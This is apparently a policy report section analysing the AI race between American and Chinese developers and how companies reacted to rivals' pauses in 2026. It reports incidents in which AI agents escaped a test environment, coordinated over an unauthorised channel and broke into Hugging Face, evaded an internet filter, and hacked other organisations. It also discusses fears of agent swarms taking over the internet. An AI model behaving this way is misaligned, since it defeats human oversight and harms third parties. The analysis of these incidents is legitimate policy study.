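To decide the case, a court would still need facts that no race model contains, including what the companies promised each other, whether they changed any training run or release date as a result, and how much choice customers had among other developers. If it applied the rule of reason, it would also ask whether joint testing or separate decisions could have achieved the same safety with less harm to competition. The federal rules of evidence would require an economist who testified about the size of the hazard to base the estimate on sufficient facts and a reliable method, so a judge would have good reason to exclude Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe, which is illustrative.

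## National rules and foreign competitors

A national law can slow every developer in a country from the same day, without the antitrust risk of a private agreement, but it does not bind developers abroad. Opponents of regulation therefore argue that a country that acts alone will lose its lead. In the American debate, the foreign competitor is nearly always China. Even Amodei accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his September essay, which warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. How much American companies can slow down without falling behind depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, and on whether they would maintain their pace if the Americans slowed down.

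### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put the lag at between three and nine months. Epoch AI compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests, using data up to December 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated one Chinese model. The Decoder reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, gives one by Mozilla. Both of these estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most, but not all, of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

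| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models and the frontier, September 2026 | 3 to 6 |

A single release can give a misleading picture of the gap between Chinese and American developers. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the race had been reset. A few months later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a broad index, compared with 65 for the best American model, according to Tom's Hardware.

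These lags are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A regulator considering a slowdown needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level. The two figures are equal only if Chinese developers advance as fast as the Americans did. If the lag were seven months and they advanced at half that speed, they would take 14 months to reach that level. The AI Futures Project gives a forward-looking figure when it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt.

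### What Chinese developers gain by following

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following includes distillation, copying proven methods, buying training data after the price has fallen, and theft. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

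The calculation uses figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months, and the American lead in months is

3.25 × log₂(R) − X = 13 − 6.5 = 6.5,

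where R is the ratio of computing power and X is what Chinese developers gain by drafting. Working from the other end, Epoch AI's seven months plus 6.5 makes 13.5, which gives the range of 13 to 14. By the same conversion, 6.5 months is two doublings, which agrees with the statement in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

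X is the weakest input. ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce and mentions DeepSeek's own experiments. In one of them, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that distillation works when a company copies its own model and can see all of its reasoning, but it is little help in estimating how many months a company gains from a rival's model whose reasoning is hidden.

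The conversion from chips to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the computing power with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of 14 to 29 months, and something other than distillation would have to explain much of the difference between that lead and the observed lag. More efficient training might explain it, but ChinaTalk doubts this because developers with more chips can run more experiments.

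Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American developers often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the lead to account for this, which is his or her own estimate, but the headline figures don't include it. Adding it would raise them to about nine months and 15 to 16 months.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American rule. One limits what developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The other lets them keep developing but makes them wait longer to release new models.

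The formula gives a rough estimate of how far a limit on computing power would set developers back. In the second column below, the gain from drafting stays at 6.5 months. In the third, drafting always recovers half the gap, which seems more likely because a closer follower has less to copy.

| American computing power | Lead if drafting gains 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead without drafting |
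|---|---|---|---|
| As now (16 times China's) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Cut by half | 3.3 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Cut by three quarters | 0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would eliminate a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The table supports this conclusion for a cut of half. With a cut of three quarters, some of the lead would remain only if drafting becomes less useful as the gap narrows or if American companies can prevent it. A tenfold cut, such as reducing capability research from 50% to 5% of computing power, would reduce the lead by 10.8 months if the same conversion applies to research.

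These losses would each happen only once. If a law froze American computing power while China's doubled every year, the United States would lose up to another 3.25 months of its lead each year. Most safety rules would cause far smaller losses than any of these. A rule that used up 5% of a developer's computing power would set it back by about a week, so the objection about China is a weak argument against testing and reporting duties.

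Delaying releases works differently. Suppose American companies release every model six months later than they do now but develop at the same speed. Foreign competitors start seven months behind the American companies' public models, or nine months behind when internal models are included.

| | Lag behind public models | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 7 | 9 |
| Chinese progress doesn't depend on American releases | 1 | 9 |
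| Delay slows Chinese developers by three months | 4 | 12 |
| Delay slows Chinese developers by six months | 7 | 15 |

The true lag never shrinks, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the lead and perhaps widen it. In the second row, however, customers would see Chinese models nearly as good as any they could buy from an American company, and voters might conclude that the rule had failed.

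The release delay reduces the lead over foreign competitors the least, but it also does less for safety. It gives testers more time before the public can misuse a model. However, it doesn't slow the growth of capability, which is the most dangerous part of the race, so it offers little protection against an internal model that escapes control.

### A first test of the estimate

Events in late 2026 offer a partial test of how much Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. On 19 November, a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

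Z.ai (Zhipu) then missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects distillation limits to affect smaller updates first and chip limits to affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

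These delays support the claim that drafting matters, but they can't confirm the 6.5 months, because both restrictions came at almost the same time. The chip rule alone may have a modest effect on the average. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. By the formula, losing the rented chips would add about 1.3 months to the lag, and losing both would add about 2.8. A company like Moonshot, which relies on foreign data centres, would lose much more than the average.

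If the safeguards hold and the lag grows towards 13 months during 2027, that would support ChinaTalk's estimate. If the lag stays at seven months despite the safeguards, Chinese developers were either less dependent than the estimate implies or quickly found other ways to keep pace.

A longer lead over foreign competitors might not make regulation any easier. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. A legislature could write a figure into the law, for example by suspending a limit if the government's own tests show that foreign competitors are less than four months behind.

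### When a laggard takes more risk

ChinaTalk treats China's choices as fixed in its arithmetic, but in formal models of races between states, the trailing state decides how much risk to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when progress in safety leads the trailing state to take more risk.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The leader is careful. If the laggard stays out, it gets 1 − e. If it rushes, it causes a disaster with probability q, and otherwise wins with probability w. Rushing is worth (1 − q)(1 − e + we), so the laggard rushes if

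q < we/(1 − e + we).

With e at 0.5 and w at 0.2, the threshold is about 17%. If rushing carries a 20% risk of disaster, the laggard does not rush, and the chance of disaster is zero. If new safety methods then halve that risk to 10%, the laggard rushes, and the chance of disaster rises to 10%.

Better safety methods backfire here only because they lower the risk below the threshold at which the laggard starts to rush. When e is 0.8, the threshold is 44%, so the laggard rushes with or without the better methods, and they halve the danger. A leader that shares safety research should therefore worry most about a rival that stays out of the race only because it fears an accident.

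In the model described earlier, from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's 2024 paper, the effect of published capabilities depends on how decisive a small lead is. Suppose the leader's odds of winning are e^(k × lead), where e is about 2.718, the lead is in months, and a higher k makes a small lead more decisive. With k at 0.075, Gan's fitted value for developers, an extra month's progress adds 1.8 percentage points to a state's chance of winning when the gap is seven months and 1.9 when the two states are level, so news that the laggard has caught up hardly changes the value of a month. With k at 0.5, the same news raises that value from 1.4 points to 12.5, which gives both states a strong reason to cut safety. News that the gap has instead grown to 14 months lowers the value from 1.4 points to 0.05.

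Public estimates of China's lag are therefore harmless in the first kind of race, but in the second they could ease or intensify competition, depending on what they show.

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In the model, cash payments fail because the laggard can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a reason to keep honoring the bargain.

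When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Export controls and measures against distillation widen the gap. That gives the United States more time to regulate alone, but it may also make a later agreement harder to reach, because a laggard that can no longer threaten to catch up has little to bargain with.

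### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can restrain one another without an agreement. If one state seeks sole dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, with attacks on its data centres. Each state expects this and so has less reason to try. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

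Suppose two states get 5 each if neither makes a bid. A successful bid gives the bidder 10 and its rival 0, but if the rival detects the bid in time and sabotages it, both get 3. If the probability of this is d, the bidder's expected payoff is 10 − 7d, so deterrence works only if d is above about 71%.

The main objection is that a state can't easily tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development. In the example, a state that suspects a bid gets 3 if it attacks. If it waits, it gets 5 if the suspicion is wrong and 0 if it is right. It does better to attack once it thinks a bid is more than 40% likely, even though its rival may well be innocent. If conflict were destructive enough to leave both states with 1, a state would attack only if it thought a bid was more than 80% likely, but any attack would do more damage.

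Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to reduce this danger by making the threat clearer and less destructive. States would agree on steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and be more open about what they are doing. This reply is reasonable but limited, because it requires much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Software improvements also leave fewer visible signs than a new data centre does, so d could fall just as the stakes rise.

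### A verified agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, says that the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans while AI systems work on alignment.

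The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At ChinaTalk's rate, a project with 1.5% of a country's computing power would be only about 20 months behind. But that rate comes from a period when everyone's computing power was growing fast, and the hidden stock presumably would not grow. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on inspectors catching nearly all new chips as well as finding the old ones.

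Semafor's columnist compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would build on it. His response doesn't answer the objection. Astral Codex Ten gives a better answer in China's case, arguing that China shares some American fears about AI and would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The same reasoning makes the agreement less attractive to the United States, and the plan assumes that American leaders will choose wisely.

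Even a signed agreement might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty on strategic weapons between Russia and the United States was suspended and then ended. The plan is therefore meant to be completed within a decade or two.

### Whether the first to arrive keeps the prize

Sabotage and Plan A both make most sense if the first country to build very advanced AI can stay ahead permanently. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to find out when this would happen. In the model, the leader's better AI spreads through its economy faster, use of the AI generates data that improve it, and the profits pay for more chips. The follower tries to catch up by imitating and investing. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions,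 the gap sometimes closed, and sometimes even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

A much simpler calculation shows why a small difference matters. If feedback adds 10% a year to a seven-month lead while imitation removes 30%, the lead shrinks to 2.3 months after five years. If the percentages are reversed, it grows to over 17 months in the same period and continues to grow.

In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is enough to make a lead permanent, but profits and data from wide use can do so without one. A country could therefore be first to a capability and still lose its lead to a rival that uses AI more widely. According to Astral Codex Ten, China plans to accept a lag in models and make up for it by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

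So far, the evidence points more toward leads fading than lasting. The UK institute's estimate of how far open models lag fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. But drafting probably explains much of that narrowing. If American companies prevent it, they may make permanent a lead that would otherwise have faded. That would increase the value of being first and therefore the incentive to race.

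Sytsma also finds that a follower does far better by acting while the gap is small. A government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent therefore has a reason to act early, by investing more, negotiating or using sabotage. However, the model assumes that developers can deploy advanced AI reliably and never lose control of it. It shows what the winner of a race might keep if the race ends safely, but leaves out the risk that racing itself destroys what the competitors hope to gain.

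## What developers did when one of them slowed down

Race models give different predictions about how a developer reacts when a rival slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma it stays fast, in Gan's fitted model it slows a little, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model it may slow as much as the rival. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training or releases more than once, so these predictions can be compared with what companies did. Both companies also had written policies that made their caution depend on their rivals.

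### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. Under the revised version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

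In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a rival that stays careful gets 6. A rival that goes fast gets 7 if OpenAI stays careful and 5 if OpenAI matches it. If the rival expects OpenAI to match it with probability m, its expected payoff from going fast is 7 − 2m, so the clause deters the rival only when m is above one half. The word "may" and the three conditions lower m, but they make it less likely that OpenAI will weaken its safeguards by mistake. The clause applies only when a rival releases a system, so it does not cover a dangerous model that a rival keeps for internal use.

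In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the public case of Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way, since it can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. A self-interested developer with a large lead would therefore slow down anyway, so promising to do so adds little. If every developer adopted this policy and none had a large lead, none would pause, even though close races are the most dangerous in that model.

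The earlier pledge was stricter, but Anthropic had always been free to rewrite its policy. In 2023 it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", two levels in its scale of safety protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released its first ASL-3 model without the detailed warning-sign tests the promise had covered. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic said its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. A developer that rewrites its own policy loses only some of its reputation, whereas one that has posted a bond loses money if it breaks its word.

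*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says Anthropic has also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival does the same. The post calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection is fair if one developer would race whatever the others did. But if all of them are in a coordination game, a developer loses nothing by making such a pledge, and it gives each rival a reason to expect that others will slow down too.

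### The pauses of August and September

The first pauses followed an accident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack.

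On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

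These pauses did not stop either company from releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But a company usually decides to train a model months before releasing it, so neither release shows how fast the company was developing its next model.

By then, OpenAI's leaders were already discussing a broader slowdown. Exame reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns on 6 September. The day before Amodei's first essay was published, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had since raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting.

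In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents would try to do. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. But he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to admit embedded evaluators. He left limits on the pace of development to coordination between companies, with government help.

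Rivals mostly agreed in public. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But they had different ideas of a slowdown. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that OpenAI now wrote a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

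Withholding AI models while research continues could make a joint slowdown harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's game-theory model with hidden capabilities, a longer gap between developing and deploying an AI model gives a developer more time to speed up in secret. Musk's proposal would lengthen that gap unless outside evaluators could see the internal models.

OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

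After OpenAI paused in September, its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

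### Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

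UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring during the pause, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay.

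The six-week delay is small compared with the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If that pace lasted a year and Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks of it, the company would still progress nearly 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since six weeks could erase half of a three-month lead for Anthropic while hardly changing the speed of the industry.

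A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards improve, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). A developer in either of the two opening games would make the same argument.

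The proposal has no numerical limit, date or inspector. Pachocki had proposed the same idea on 22 November, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to it. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But he wants a law to enforce the limits, while OpenAI relies on agreement between developers. It is too soon to tell whether either text has changed how fast a rival trains its models.

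### Four explanations

One explanation is that developers slowed down because a rival had. The clearest evidence is Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, which came within a day of Amodei's and referred to it, though admitting evaluators doesn't slow a developer much. Anthropic's delay also fits, since it followed OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei did not give the pause as a reason. There is also weak evidence that Anthropic expected its rivals to keep going. Tech Trenches quotes the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but prospectuses list even remote risks.

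Google is the rival most likely to have used the pauses to gain ground. It released four models in the weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it must have started work on most of them well before that and might have released them on the same dates anyway. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If he is right, rivals kept advancing during that pause, which lasted much longer than six weeks.

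A shared shock could have slowed both companies without either reacting to the other. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that raises its estimate of the hazard far enough wants to slow down even if its rival never will. Amodei's first essay fits this explanation well, because he urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The August pauses also fit, because they came soon after the first disclosures. But Google did not visibly slow down. It disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and it released four new models that autumn.

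Amodei also argues that slowing down has become more useful because researchers can now learn much about controlling powerful AI from current models, while the models of 2023 were too weak for that. In the pacing model, this corresponds to a rise in g, the speed of safety progress, which makes slowing down more attractive to every firm at the same time. Developers could therefore all have changed their minds independently.

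Commercial motives are the hardest to assess, because a pause can both lose and make a developer money. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors may have liked the delay. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. AI shares had fallen after the September essay.

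The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it was postponing pre-training "for more than a month", so it didn't invent the delay after the listing to attract attention, though it may have chosen when to publicise it. According to Martin, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help that listing.

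A developer short of computing power could also lose little by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity, Siddiqui reports. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had already listed limited capacity in August among the possible reasons for the lull, along with a wish to cut spending before a listing and genuine fear of losing control.

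A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress leaked in October, and it gives some support to the company's critics. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including an agency that can block models and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic may have tailored the draft to what it thought Congress would pass, and soon after the leak it promised to revise the part on state law.

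The shared shock best explains the August pauses, because they closely followed the incidents and both companies cited safety and security problems. It probably also contributed to Anthropic's six-week delay, although Amodei said no specific incident had caused it. Rivals clearly influenced what each company said and what it promised on evaluators, but it is much less certain whether they influenced the pace of development.

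### Why the events can't settle the matter

The theories predict effects too small to detect in release dates. In Gan's three-developer race, when one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, which slows them by only about 16%. A model that would have taken six months then takes about seven. Release dates vary by more than a month for many other reasons, and a rival's six-week delay should have a much smaller effect than a near-total stop.

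A short delay is also weak evidence of a company's motives. In Gan's fitted model, racing developers have already chosen the speed at which the gain from hurrying balances the added danger. A purely selfish developer could therefore delay by a few weeks with almost no net loss, and a generous one would do the same.

There are also too few events to show whether one developer's pause leads others to slow down. Suppose a developer slows down in 30% of ordinary two-month periods and in 60% of those that follow a rival's pause. A researcher would need about 42 periods of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, and July to December contains only three periods in total. Counting each developer separately adds observations, but they are not independent, because all the developers were reacting to the same incidents.

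Outsiders know only about the pauses that companies announce. Google could have delayed a training run without telling anyone, and Anthropic could have planned a January start before it mentioned November. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. A developer that wants credit for caution is more likely to announce a pause, so the public record probably exaggerates how often pauses accompany public calls for restraint.

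### Records that could separate the explanations

Internal records would help because the explanations predict changes at different times and different uses of computing power.

| Explanation | When a rival's capability research would slow | Where the computing power would go |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a pause | After the rival learns of the pause | Safety research |
| Rivals gain ground | It would keep its speed or accelerate | Capability research |
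| Shared shock | After the incident, even if the rival knows of no pause | Safety research and security |
| Commercial motives | Around share listings or chip shortages | Paying customers |

The dates on which internal models reached each level of capability would show whether progress slowed. OpenAI has begun to publish the logarithm of its models' perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47%.

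Pachocki acknowledges that developers can't easily compare such scores because each developer uses different data. That matters less here, since a researcher would only need to see whether each developer's own curve changed slope after an incident or a rival's pause. A more serious limitation is that the August pauses affected reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so they might not show up in these scores at all.

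Weekly figures on how a company divides its computing power would show such a pause directly, and whether the company moved its chips to safety research or to customers. That is the main difference between a shared shock and a chip shortage. The time from the end of training to first internal use, and then to release, would show whether a developer hurried its testing when a rival released a model. OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards makes this especially relevant.

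The most informative cases would be pauses that a company kept secret at first. Anthropic decided to delay pre-training some time before disclosing this on 26 October. If a rival slowed down between the decision and the disclosure, it can't have been responding to the disclosure, although it might have heard about the decision privately. The consumers' antitrust suit could reveal some private conversations of this kind between developers.

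Embedded evaluators are in the best position to collect these records. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A regulator could ask for less than that, such as a confidential monthly report from every developer, in the same format, with the dates of major training runs, the division of computing power and the time spent on testing. It would need to start collecting reports before the next pause to learn each developer's normal pace.
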